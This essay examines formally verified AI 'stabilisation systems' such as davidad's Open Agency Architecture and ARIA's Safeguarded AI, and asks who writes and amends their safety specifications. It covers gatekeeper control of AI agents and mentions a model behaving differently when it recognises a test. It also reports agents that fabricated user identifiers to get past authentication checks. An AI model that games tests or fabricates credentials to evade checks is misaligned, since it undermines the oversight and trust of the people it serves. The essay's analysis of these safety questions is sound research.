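# Who Writes and Amends the Safety Specification of a Verified AI System: The Risk of Entrenchment

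## Formally verified AI as a plan to end the period of acute AI risk

A formally verified AI system comes with a mathematical proof that its behaviour stays within written limits. Those limits form the safety specification, a mathematical statement of which effects of the system are acceptable, often with a cap on the probability of breaking it. Engineers already use such proofs for small, critical pieces of software. Some AI safety researchers propose building a powerful AI system, proving that it obeys a safety specification, and then using it to stop anyone from causing a global catastrophe with advanced AI.

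A system with that job is a stabilisation system, and the states, companies or coalitions that build, authorise and run it are its deployers. For example, a stabilisation system might monitor the world's large computing centres and block any very large AI training run unless the operator is on a licence list. A proof could show that the system does exactly this, but people would still have to make the political decisions about how large "very large" is, who gets a licence, and who may change the list later.

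### Proving that a program works

A small Java function can illustrate formal verification. The function should return the absolute value of a whole number, so that both 5 and −5 give 5. The code flips the sign of a negative number and leaves any other number unchanged. The specification requires that, for every input, the result is zero or more and equals either the input or the input with its sign flipped.

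A tester runs the function on some inputs and checks the results. Java stores an ordinary whole number in 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion different inputs, and a proof has to cover all of them. If the input is zero or more, the code returns it unchanged and the specification holds. If the input is negative, the code flips the sign and the result should be positive. This fails for the lowest 32-bit number, −2,147,483,648, because the highest is 2,147,483,647. The flipped number doesn't fit, so Java returns −2,147,483,648 again, which violates the specification. A million random tests have about one chance in 4,300 of including that input.

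The programmer can now repair the code, or can rewrite the specification to exclude that input. Either way the proof goes through. (The second option leaves the program exactly as it was and changes only the promise.)

ARIA (2026), the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, describes formal methods as mathematical proof that a system's behaviour stays within its specification, which rules out whole classes of attack. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a research programme that ARIA funds, cites HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. The verified components from HACMS, among them the operating-system core seL4, withstood sustained mock attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The effort required for proofs has scaled poorly with system size, but Ammann is betting that AI tools will change that.

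### World model, safety specification, verifier

The Java function only returns a number, but a system that can shut down a computing centre affects the world, and a proof about its outputs alone wouldn't show whether those effects are acceptable. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes what a proof about effects would need. Its seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

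They object that current practice relies on testing, which can find failures but can't show that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, and users got around its safety measures within a day. A capable system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. So they propose a family of methods, "guaranteed safe AI", with three parts.

The world model is a mathematical description of the system's environment, used to work out what would happen if the system took a given action. For the licensing system it would have to cover chips, buildings, power supplies, and the people who run them. People are hard to model, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest writing down a set of things a person might do and requiring the proof to hold for every one of them, rather than predicting what each person will do. The model would then cover an operator who hides chips in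 a warehouse, without anyone having to estimate how likely that is. The same paper ranks world models by how much safety they would give, from no world model, through a trained simulator whose workings nobody understands, to models that human experts have fully audited and models with a verified link to the laws of physics.

The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, in the terms of the world model. For the licensing system, it might require that the probability of an unlicensed run above the size limit going ahead in a given year be below one in a million. Engineers routinely write specifications for narrow machines, such as robots that must not collide with things, but the task gets much harder in more open settings. "Never give harmful advice" is hard to specify because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who takes it.

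The verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, and the checkable proof it accepts is the certificate. The approach depends on proofs being easy to check even when they are extremely hard to find. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the first version of the ARIA thesis, proposes that powerful AI systems, which nobody has to trust, search for proofs, and that a simple, verified checker accept or reject what they find. The definition of a guarantee is loose enough to include a bound on the probability of failure.

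### The Open Agency Architecture

The software engineer David Dalrymple published the best-known plan for a stabilisation system of this kind, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, in December 2022 under the name davidad, and labelled it an early draft. The term "open agency" contrasts the design with a single AI agent that learns and acts as one opaque whole. In *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*, a 2023 explanation that Dalrymple proofread, Kolly and Segerie compare the arrangement to an international organisation.

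First, AI services draft formal models of how the world works, and humans review the drafts much as programmers review each other's code. A version-control system records who approved each piece and where reviewers left disagreements unresolved.

In the next step, elicitation, other AI services help stakeholders state what they want in the formal language of the world model. Some of these services show stakeholders what they forgot by producing imagined futures that satisfy every stated wish but that people would hate. davidad wants a conservative property rather than a full account of human values. It would limit some of the worst outcomes and secure a minimum of good ones, such as everyone keeping access to enough resources for their previous standard of living.

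With both in place, a learning algorithm trains in the world model rather than the real world, searching for a policy, a rule for what the system does in each situation. A verified simulator looks for ways each candidate policy could go wrong and feeds them back into training. A model checker then tries to prove bounds on the policy's performance. AI tools may speed up the checker, but by design they can't affect whether its answer is correct.

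Usually several policies will pass, and they will favour different people. A bargaining solver estimates what each policy is worth to each stakeholder and picks one where no stakeholder could do better without another doing worse. The stakeholders then read reports on the policy and on where the world is heading without it, and decide whether to go ahead, either by weighted majority vote or by some procedure that a weighted majority prefers. If they go ahead, a top-level policy operates for a limited time and assigns narrow, short tasks to smaller systems.

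In the licensing example, the list and the size limit would enter at the elicitation step, the bargaining solver would choose how to enforce them, and the vote would switch the system on.

The plan rests on some large bets. One is that scientists can write a world model that is good enough to end the danger and that they can still understand. Another is that humanity would very likely survive if a set of conditions simple enough for humans to understand were met. Kolly and Segerie report Dalrymple's analogy that you can protect your hearing by keeping sound below 80 decibels, without understanding music. They were not fully convinced, because conditions that keep people safe for a few weeks may not be enough for a system that runs for decades. A further bet is that proofs can reach systems of the necessary size. Researchers could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million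 in 2022, but as of the 2023 explanation, model-checking of agents that learn by trial and error still worked only in simple environments.

davidad expected that if a bet failed, people would find out before deployment, which would make the attempt a flop and not a catastrophe. That is easier to believe about the proof than about the conditions. Engineers would notice if they couldn't find a proof. They might well not notice a missing condition.

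### What "ending the acute risk period" would involve

The acute risk period is the time during which some actor could cause a global catastrophe with advanced AI and nothing reliably prevents it. The catastrophes Dalrymple had in mind include a person using an AI system to destroy or take over the world, and the system doing so itself. They also include AI systems squeezing humans out of the economy through many individually harmless transactions, and armies that rely on AI drifting into pre-emptive strikes.

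Ending the period of acute AI risk requires making it impossible for anyone to build dangerous AI, including people who never agreed to the plan. One company making its own systems safe isn't enough, because other companies may not do the same. The licensing system therefore has to block other people's training runs.

Critics ask whether the plan amounts to a pivotal act, meaning one actor's drastic, irreversible intervention to end the danger. Kolly and Segerie use the milder phrase "pivotal process" for what the system would carry out, but their examples of what stakeholders might choose, nanobots everywhere and a very persuasive chatbot, are drastic. A footnote by davidad also allows for an initial period in which the system builds planetary-scale infrastructure. But the plan includes many stakeholders, a vote before anything happens and a time limit. In Kolly and Segerie's account, people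 can also delete the top-level policy and go through the steps again. Deleting the policy wouldn't remove anything the system had already built, so the objection that the plan is irreversible has some force, even if the objection that one actor would be acting alone does not.

How far that second charge fails depends on who is in the coalition. Dalrymple considers a strategy good if it is a strong improvement over the default for what he calls an "implementation-adequate coalition", roughly a weighted majority of the strategically relevant AI decision-makers. He judges improvement by their actual preferences, assuming they are well informed.

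Suppose that three companies and two governments matter, with weights of 30, 20 and 10 for the companies and 25 and 15 for the governments. If the two larger companies and the larger government all prefer the licensing system to the status quo, they hold 75 of the 100 points and the plan meets the criterion. The sum doesn't include a university whose training run the system would block, or anyone who lives in a country without a serious AI industry.

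Dalrymple drew the line there because he thought that decision-makers could negotiate their way to a strategy that cleared this bar, and that anything below it would need victories in governance that he considered unrealistic. Because the criterion tests only whether a plan could happen, someone could accept it for that purpose and still reject it completely as a test of whether the plan is fair to the public. A defender might reply that governments answer to voters, and that the stakeholders at the elicitation step could be a much larger group than the coalition. That may be so, but Kolly and Segerie leave open who the stakeholders would be (countries, religions, companies, future generations?), how to represent them, and how much weight each would get.

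### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

Dalrymple took a version of the plan to ARIA and became the director of its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. In March 2024 he added a note to the 2022 post saying that his new thesis had made it largely outdated. The thesis centres on a more modest idea, a "gatekeeper" AI system that works out the consequences of what another AI agent might do and keeps that agent within agreed limits. ARIA would first demonstrate it in a narrow field such as balancing an electricity grid.

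The larger ambition remained in a passage on how the programme might change the world. Dalrymple argued that rival AI developers would have reason to cooperate if they believed that verified systems could make the world safe from rogue AI in under 15 years and would yield more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way. Cooperation would then be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no developer would gain by abandoning it alone. He put the perception at the time at 30 years and 3%, and hoped that a successful programme would move it to 13 years and 6%. These figures are unmeasured inputs to a simplified model.

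Under this plan, nine research teams were starting work on applications in April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). In a November 2025 interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He had planned to pay a dedicated team to develop the machine-learning abilities that the gatekeeper needed, but now thought that many of them would arrive anyway. ARIA cancelled the competition for that funding shortly before applications closed.

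Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, then succeeded him as director, and he became a technical adviser. In her thesis of May 2026, she moves the £18 million meant for machine learning into tools for writing and checking proofs. She also drops a central hope of the first version, writing that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper has become less likely and that the programme will therefore work on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. A smaller strand funds research into how affected people could help set specifications. According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the original applications work assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and events proved this assumption wrong. The page also announces £22 million for eight projects, on subjects from containing AI agents to protecting the code on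 millions of Android phones. The programme ends in late 2027.

These projects call for proofs about specific software and hardware, often with AI doing the proving. That is far from a proof about an AI system that polices the world's computing centres. No such system exists, nor does the kind of world model it would need. In a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple says the world-modelling work ARIA has funded is so far mostly theory, with useful tools due at the end of 2027.

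He also says he has given up the plan's premise. From 2022 to 2025 he assumed that everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous would agree to use AI only by a safe method. He no longer thinks this is politically feasible, partly because China is trying to do without the Dutch company ASML's chip-making machines, which he says makes a joint slowdown a bad bet for both sides. He thinks a sufficiently alarming accident could still bring about the agreement but is unlikely to. He remains confident that people could build safe containers for AI and prove useful things about what comes out of them, at least for narrow tasks.

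## What a proof covers and what it leaves to the specification's authors

Every certificate for a verified AI system supports a claim of the same form. Take a policy π, a safety specification φ, a set M of world models, and a small number ε. The claim is:

For every world model m in M, Pr(π violates φ in m) ≤ ε.

For the licensing system, π might be a program that reads power and network data from computing centres and decides which training runs to block. If ε is one in a million per year, the certificate shows that, under every model in M, the chance of a forbidden run going ahead in a given year is at most one in a million. The same bound holds in the real world if one of those models is true.

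### What the verifier takes as input

Dalrymple and colleagues define the parts of a safety guarantee in an appendix. A policy is a function that takes everything the system has seen and done so far and returns probabilities for its next action. A world model takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what might happen next, so a single model can contain many possibilities. A specification gives each pair of a policy and a world model a number between 0 and 1, which can represent the probability of a violation. The verifier for that specification takes the policy and the world model and computes a range for the number. If the range lies in "some permissible set", the system counts as guaranteed safe.

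Suppose the verifier returns a range from 0 to 0.0000004, and the permissible set is everything up to 0.000001. The system passes, and the calculation doesn't depend on who wrote the specification. If an elected assembly and a company's legal department wrote identical specifications, the verifier would return the same answer for both, as it should. The appendix also leaves the permissible set open, so somebody has to choose how much risk is acceptable, and that person's identity isn't an input to the calculation either.

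### The definition of a guaranteed safe system

In the main text of the same paper, Definition 3.1 sets three criteria for a guaranteed safe AI system:

- The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which "should ideally be determined by collective deliberation".
- The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.
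- The world model covers all future effects that are relevant to the specification, and errs on the side of including too much where this is feasible.

The certificate establishes the verifier's guarantee, but not that the world model covers everything it should. People have to check that separately, for example by having experts audit the model.

A footnote in the paper gives a way to estimate how much this matters. If the chance that the world model is wrong is at most δ per step, then a policy that provably satisfies its specification for n steps in the model should do so in the real world with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. If a step is an hour and δ is one in a million, the chance that the model fails at some point during a year (8,760 hours) could be as high as 0.9%, almost 9,000 times the one-in-a-million bound on the certificate.

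The coverage criterion applies only to effects relevant to the specification. If the specification mentions only training runs, the world model doesn't have to include the university that loses a research project or the change in computing prices for everyone else. The modellers can leave out whatever the authors leave out of the specification, and the certificate will be just as valid.

The definition says only that the remaining criterion, collective deliberation, "should ideally" be met, and it doesn't specify whose deliberation would count. The appendix drops this criterion and defines a guaranteed safe system as a policy, a world model, a specification and a verifier that fit together. This is defensible in a technical paper, and Dalrymple and colleagues write that they are mainly addressing the technical part of a problem that is also societal. But someone who hears that a system is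 "guaranteed safe" could easily assume that it meets all three criteria, when only one of them comes with a proof.

A certificate could also cover a little of the deliberation. *AI Alignment Has Two Problems. The Field Is Only Solving One*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone who used to work at the blockchain organisation Arbitrum, proposes that an independent institution bring together ordinary people from different regions and backgrounds to settle the basic principles for AI systems. They would deliberate in public for months and then publish a cryptographic commitment to the result, which works like a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. Anyone could then check whether a company had deployed the specification the group adopted or quietly swapped in a different one. The check wouldn't show that the organisers chose the members fairly or that the members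 heard from the people who stood to lose.

### One proof for every licence list

Now make the licensing example precise. The system blocks any training run above 10²⁷ operations unless its operator is on list L. (A hundred thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 116 days to do that much.)

When a run is about to pass the limit, the system looks up the operator in L and cuts the run off unless the operator is listed. The proof has to show that, in every world model in M, the system counts operations correctly, the lookup gives the right answer and cutting off a run works. No step of the proof uses the names on the list, so it holds for every L, just as a proof that a program sorts numbers correctly holds whichever numbers you sort.

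If forty organisations might want to train large models, there are about 1.1 trillion possible lists of those allowed to do so, and one proof covers all of them. The proof is equally valid whether the list includes all forty organisations, includes none, or leaves out a company because it criticised the deployers.

Whoever can edit L holds the power, and who that is depends on how the engineers build the system. If L is a file that the system consults, anyone with write access to the file can remove a rival in a few seconds, and the certificate stays valid without a new proof. If the engineers write the names into the specification itself, each change requires a new certificate, but the new proof will be almost identical to the old one and the verifier will accept it. The power then belongs to whoever can install a new specification. Engineers could also write an amendment rule into the specification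 so that L changes only when certain people sign, but somebody has to choose those people.

The proof does limit what the editor of L can do. The editor can decide who trains large models but can't use the system to shut down a hospital's computers, because no version of the list makes a small workload count as a large training run. That limit is useful to anyone who distrusts the deployers, but it doesn't help an organisation that wants to train a large model against their wishes.

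Dalrymple and colleagues sketch the closest published example to this system, an AI that manages a shared data centre and keeps unauthorised applications from using its computing power. Its specification includes compliance with legal limits on compute, so a legislature in effect writes part of it. This is a reasonable way to settle authorship within one country, but a stabilisation system has to block runs in many countries, and its deployers would have to decide whose law to encode.

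### When the specification misses what its authors meant

The specification can be bad even when the proof is correct and the world model is accurate. Its authors may fail to write down what they meant, or they may express it exactly and find that other people reject it.

Engineers distinguish between verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that the specification serves its purpose. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a list of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors, makes the same distinction. Validation helps when the specification's authors have made a mistake, but it doesn't help people who object to the purpose.

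As an example of a mistake, suppose that a company not on L trains a model for 6 × 10²⁶ operations, saves it, and resumes the next day in what it registers as a new run of the same size. The total of 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations is over the limit, but neither run is. The system allows both, in compliance with its specification. The authors would all agree that the specification needs fixing.

Dalrymple and colleagues link this type of problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. A specification that uses a stand-in for what its authors care about may therefore have to be very accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues worry mainly about a powerful AI system exploiting a gap between the two, but an operator who wants to train a model has just as much reason to look for one. They also point out that most approaches to AI safety need some formal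 statement of what the system should do, so the problem isn't specific to verified systems. They expect AI to help by criticising drafts and generating cases on which two drafts disagree. Such a tool might well flag whether two runs on the same model count as one.

An AI system can translate a person's intentions into well-formed formal language and still get the meaning wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents that run on language models, reports results from a benchmark called Planetarium. In this benchmark, a model translates an ordinary description of a planning problem into a formal planning language, and an automatic check compares the translation with a correct one. OpenAI's GPT-4o produced well-formed translations 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations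 had the right meaning. The best model with extra training for the task got the meaning right 34.2% of the time.

Out of every 1,000 translations by GPT-4o, 961 were well-formed and 248 were correct, so about 713 were well-formed but described a different problem. A verifier given one of those 713 could not detect the error.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably do better. The benchmark also covers planning problems rather than safety rules. Dantas and colleagues give the figures the lowest of four certainty ratings because they rest on a single benchmark. The exact rates therefore deserve little weight. The gap between well-formed output and correct output matters more, because a grammar check can't detect it.

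Finding the errors requires a correct version to compare with. Planetarium supplies one, but nobody has one for a new task like policing the world's computing centres, so the only reference is what the specification's authors had in mind. One tool in the review, NL2Spec, addresses this by letting the user clear up ambiguous requirements. This raised accuracy from 44.4% to 86.1% on its own test, which isn't comparable with Planetarium.

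That solution moves some of the policy-making to whoever answers the tool's questions. Suppose one question is whether "operator" means the company that owns the chips or the customer who rents them. If a large cloud company is on L, the first answer allows all of its customers to train large models, while the second allows only those on L to do so. An engineer could choose between them without realising that this was a licensing decision.

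The system also has to know that operators are who they claim to be, because a company that is not on L would have a strong incentive to use the name of one that is. Dantas and colleagues describe an experiment in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of the unsafe actions of two AI agents that handled customer transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, mainly because they made up user identifiers to get past the authentication checks. Nobody has replicated the study, and the agents ran on fairly small models. But of the seven verification and enforcement systems that the review compares, six don't address credentials and the seventh does so only partly.

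### When the specification states exactly what its authors meant

If the deployers left a rival off the list on purpose, they would see nothing to fix, and better translation tools would only help them exclude the rival more reliably.

In an appendix titled "Specification as a power structure", Dantas and colleagues argue that whoever writes the specification determines which behaviours the system permits and which it blocks. Specifications that come from company policies may protect the business at the expense of its users, and those that come from regulations may lag behind the technology. They suggest public libraries of specifications with named authors and a record of every version. They cite no evidence for any of this, but the main point hardly needs any, since it follows from what a specification is. A public record would let the excluded company see who removed it and when, but it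 wouldn't give the company any way to reverse the removal.

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is an example of a system under its owner's control. The Effective Altruism Forum essay reports that Musk announced in July 2025 that Grok had improved significantly, that by 8 July it was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler", and that xAI later acknowledged that Grok had aligned itself with what Musk might have said on a topic. The essayist concludes that, because Musk owns both xAI and the platform that distributes Grok and controls its training, Grok worked exactly as its specifier intended.

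Those facts show that Musk could have changed Grok, but not that he wanted it to praise Hitler. A clumsy attempt to make the chatbot more outspoken could have produced the same posts, in which case the author failed to specify what they meant. The claim about Musk's opinions is better evidence of owner control. If it's accurate, people who asked Grok about a contested topic could get its owner's view, whether or not anyone at xAI had planned it.

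Grok also had no formal specification and no proof. If xAI had written a specification that required Grok to agree with Musk and then proved that Grok met it, the same problem would have occurred more reliably.

*AI Alignment Has Two Problems. The Field Is Only Solving One* goes further, arguing that you can't get the technical specification right until you have settled who gets to specify. The licence list is a counterexample, because engineers can get everything right for every possible L without anyone having settled who should choose L. Unfortunately, this means technical success won't force anyone to deal with the political question.

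### What a proof adds to an ordinary rule

An obvious objection is that all rules have authors, including the tax code and the rules on which companies may export advanced chips. People argue about those rules and change them, and they don't usually think it especially dangerous that somebody wrote them.

The objection is right that authorship is nothing new, but a proof adds exact enforcement. Suppose that a university that is not on L needs a training run of 1.1 × 10²⁷ operations during an epidemic. A human licensing officer could call a minister and let it through. The verified system will block it, because letting it through would be a violation, and the proof puts the probability of a violation below one in a million. The specification's authors could include an exception for emergencies, but they would have to think of it in advance and decide who can declare an emergency.

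Exact enforcement has advantages too. An official who can make an exception for a university can also make one for a friend, or for a company that pays, so people without influence might reasonably prefer a system that makes no exceptions. But ordinary rules are tolerable partly because the people who apply them can ignore a stupid rule or delay a cruel one. A verified system doesn't allow that discretion, so almost everything depends on what the specification's authors wrote.

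A proof can also make a rule look more neutral than it is. A deployer could truthfully announce that mathematicians have verified the licensing system, and many people would trust the list more as a result. Dantas and colleagues warn of a "completeness illusion", in which a certificate leads people to expect safety even though the specification leaves out important properties. A complete but unfair specification could mislead people in a similar way. Dantas and colleagues cite no study of how many people would make this mistake.

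Dalrymple and colleagues argue that formal specifications make democratic oversight easier, because outsiders can read and challenge them. In other safety-critical industries, a developer has to state the assumptions behind its safety case, and a regulator can reject them. They add that certificates let parties who don't trust each other confirm that a system follows an agreed specification, and compare this with the inspections that made some nuclear treaties possible.

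This argument is strong when the alternative is an AI system that learned its behaviour from data, because anyone can read L and see who is missing, but nobody can read a licensing policy off a neural network. But the deployers would have to publish L, and the people affected by the rest of the specification would have to be able to understand it. Dantas and colleagues note that using formal specification languages correctly takes expert knowledge, and that there are far too few experts for all the places where people want to deploy AI agents.

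Oversight also requires an independent body that can refuse approval, as an aircraft regulator can ground a manufacturer's planes. The coalition that would deploy a stabilisation system is likely to include the most powerful governments, which would otherwise do the regulating. A university that is not on L could read the specification and confirm that the system would block its run, but it could appeal only to the coalition that wrote the list.

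## Political choices inside a safety specification

Some political choices in a safety specification are easy to see, such as which names go on a licence list. Others are harder to spot because they are written as numbers or definitions and look like engineering. People may not notice that they disagree about such a choice until someone works out its effects.

Policymakers disagree about what "safe" means. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American policy documents. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treats safety as keeping the risks of normal use acceptably low, and counts discrimination among the harms. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, is mainly about AI models that could cause mass casualties or very large financial damage. A hiring model that rejects women could be safe under the bill and unsafe under the Blueprint, and a model that follows the Blueprint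 could still cause a catastrophe. An engineer defining "safe" in a formal language must choose one of these meanings or combine them.

### A safe distance between two cars

Mobileye, which sells driving technology to carmakers, has written a formal definition of safe driving and proved results about it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) call it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS aims to ensure that the car never causes an accident. No company can promise that its car will never be in an accident, because a car surrounded by others can't escape if one of them swerves into it.

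The simplest rule is about following another car. Suppose the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the rule allows for. The rear car takes a moment to respond, and in the worst case it is still accelerating during that moment. Then it brakes until it stops. The safe distance is whatever the rear car covers minus whatever the front car covers:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_rear) − v_f² / (2·b_front)

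If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a is the highest acceleration during that time. The rear car must brake at b_rear or harder, and the formula assumes that the front car won't brake harder than b_front.

Suppose one car follows another, both travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The front car brakes at its maximum of 8 m/s² and stops after 56.3 metres. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and accelerates at 3 m/s² during that time, so it covers 15.4 metres and reaches 31.5 metres per second before it brakes. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 124.0 metres to stop, so the safe distance is about 83 metres. If it brakes at 6 m/s², it needs another 82.7 metres, and the safe distance is about 42 metres.

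By the theorem, a car following the rule never hits the car in front, as long as the front car doesn't brake harder than b_front or drive backwards. The theorem holds for both distances. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a proof of collision avoidance along a lane, checked by the theorem prover KeYmaera X, but no proof of this kind can help anyone choose between 4 and 6.

If cars are 5 metres long and keep exactly the safe distance, one lane carries about 2,300 cars an hour when that distance is 42 metres and about 1,200 when it is 83 metres. But if a car follows at 42 metres and its brakes can slow it at only 4 m/s², in the worst case it hits the stopped car in front at about 65 km/h. The shorter distance benefits commuters and any company that wants its cars to be pleasant to ride in, while the people in the front car bear much of the risk.

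Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a very high value for b_front makes the model more realistic about emergencies but makes the car extremely defensive. At the limit, the car treats every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and the two distances grow to about 139 and 98 metres. They want regulators to set the values, possibly with different ones for wet roads or for human drivers, which is a good answer to the question of who should choose the numbers.

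Mobileye also chose the form of the rule. RSS interprets the "duty of care" in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that the duty's meaning follows social norms, which change over time and which courts gradually clarify. They wanted their interpretation to match human judgement, to be easy to verify, and to permit agile driving, because overly defensive cars would block traffic and limit sales.

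The wish for easy verification influenced which duties road users owe one another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider also requiring the front car to speed up a little when another car approaches fast from behind. Some drivers would regard that as ordinary courtesy. But the front car may also have to brake for the vehicle ahead of it, so the two duties could conflict, and a proof would then have to cover all the cars together. This would take more computing power and a different proof technique, so the front car has no such duty.

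*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) rewrites RSS in a logic of obligations and permissions. It calls the line between assertive and aggressive driving "fundamentally social" because that line depends on what a particular society accepts. The equations can't show where the line is, but they can help people follow it once somebody has drawn it.

Mobileye's overall target is another judgement about society. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the chance of a fatal accident at one in a million per hour of human driving, and assume that people will accept machines only at one in a billion, a figure inspired by airbags and aviation. Someone could reasonably want a looser target, because a stricter one isn't always safer if it delays cars that already drive better than people. Over a billion hours of driving, humans at that rate would have about 1,000 fatal accidents, and cars that were only ten times safer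 would have about 100. If such cars were ready now, holding them back until they reached one in a billion would lead to about 900 more fatal accidents for every billion hours that people drove in the meantime.

### How much a large disaster should count

A single limit on the chance of a fatal accident does not distinguish a crash that kills one person from a disaster that kills a thousand. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation often use a risk curve, also called an F-N curve, which relates the frequency F of events to the number N of people they kill. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme wanted to adapt these curves to AI. In October 2024 it called for proposals on how to find out which curves society would accept, for use in safety evaluations and deployment decisions.

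Consider two limits on the yearly chance of an event that kills N or more people. One is 10⁻³/N and the other is 10⁻³/N².

| People killed (N) | Limit of 10⁻³/N | Limit of 10⁻³/N² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| 1 million | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10¹⁵ |

Suppose a stabilisation system has a yearly chance of 10⁻⁷ of causing an accident that kills 1,000 people, and carries no other risk. It passes the 10⁻³/N limit by a factor of ten but fails the 10⁻³/N² limit by a factor of a hundred. Everyone could accept the proof and the world model and still disagree about whether the system was safe.

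The disagreement is about how to compare one large disaster with many small ones. The 10⁻³/N limit caps the chance of an event multiplied by its number of deaths at one in a thousand, whatever the event's size, so a death counts the same whether the victim dies alone or with 999 others. The 10⁻³/N² limit caps that product at one in a million for events that kill 1,000 people, which is a thousand times stricter.

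There are good reasons for being stricter. A disaster can destroy a town's hospitals, families and local government at once, leaving the survivors without the people who would have helped them. If the disaster is large enough, nobody recovers. But under the 10⁻³/N² limit, a system that kills more people on average can pass while a safer one fails. A rival system with a yearly chance of 1 in 2,000 of killing one person, and no other risk, would pass both limits, although its expected death toll is five times that of the system that failed. Some people would accept the extra deaths to avoid mass death, and others would say that each of the extra victims had an equal claim to protection.

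At the far end of the curve, for an event that kills all 8 billion people, the limits come to about 1 in 8 trillion a year and about 1 in 6 × 10²². No world model is nearly reliable enough to support either figure as a claim about the real world. Regulators would have to either take the limits literally and forbid any system that could conceivably cause extinction, probably including a stabilisation system, or count only the risks inside the model.

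Deployers will object that a stabilisation system is meant to prevent catastrophes, so its own risks should be weighed against the risks it removes. If the world faces a 1% chance of catastrophe every year without the system, a one-in-a-million chance of causing one looks tiny. This is a strong argument if the 1% is right, but the people who estimated it may also be the ones who want to deploy the system. davidad made a related choice in a footnote to his plan. While the system builds its infrastructure, the specification would score only the difference the system's actions make, so dangers that would exist anyway wouldn't count against the system.

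### Fifty-two versions of one speed limit

Lawmakers have already settled some of these questions in ordinary language, so people writing a specification might hope to copy the law. A speed limit seems well suited to this because it is already a number.

Lisa Shay, Gregory Conti and John Nelson, who taught at West Point, and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog tested this in an experiment they presented in 2013. According to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on the Oxford ethics blog Practical Ethics, 52 programmers working separately each wrote a program to compare a car's recorded speed over an hour-long commute with the speed limits and issue mock tickets. Some programs issued no tickets, while another issued one for every sensor reading above the limit.

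Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) adds that the programmers were third-year computer science students with two weeks to finish. There were three groups:

- One group had to implement "the letter of the law".
- Another also received a written specification, which a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked.
- The remaining group also heard the specification explained aloud.

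Some students, especially in the letter-of-the-law group, found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would. Most officers ignore the first 5 to 10 miles per hour over the speed limit.

Suppose a sensor takes one reading a second, and a driver spends three stretches of 200 seconds at 4 miles per hour above the limit. A program that treats each reading as an offence issues 600 tickets. A program that treats each continuous stretch as an offence issues three, and a program with a tolerance of 5 miles per hour issues none. Lawmakers didn't have to settle this, because no officer with a speed gun took 600 readings of one car. People designing a licensing system would face the same question when they decided whether two halves of a training run count as one run.

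Besides being kind, tolerance keeps a program from fining drivers who are trying to obey the speed limit. In the experiment, hills pushed the car above the limit even when its cruise control was set exactly at the limit.

The evidence is limited because the programmers were students without legal training and had data from only one commute. Professionals might have agreed with one another more. Shay, Hartzog and their colleagues suggest that the variation would shrink if a legislature or police authority drafted a proper software specification and tested programs against it. That seems right, but whoever drafted the specification would then be choosing between 600 tickets and three, and the choice would apply to every driver.

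Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, argue that lawmakers wrote many laws assuming that officials would be lenient and use their discretion. If so, a program that enforces the exact words is harsher than the legislature intended. They recommend conserving inefficiency, meaning that an agency that automates one stage of enforcement, such as surveillance, should keep human judgement or some other slack in a later stage, such as deciding guilt or carrying out the punishment.

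This remedy is difficult to apply to a verified system, because writing leniency into the specification only changes the limit. If the speed limit is 65 miles per hour and the program ignores the first 5 miles per hour over it, the limit is really 70, and drivers will soon learn that. To keep the slack that Hartzog and colleagues want, the deployers of a licensing system could require an official to confirm each decision to cut off a training run. But then the proof wouldn't show that the system stops every forbidden run, because the official could refuse.

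### Minimal specifications

A defender of stabilisation systems could reply that such a system doesn't need answers to most of these questions. Its only purpose is to prevent a catastrophe, not to drive well or police wisely, so a short list of forbidden outcomes might be enough.

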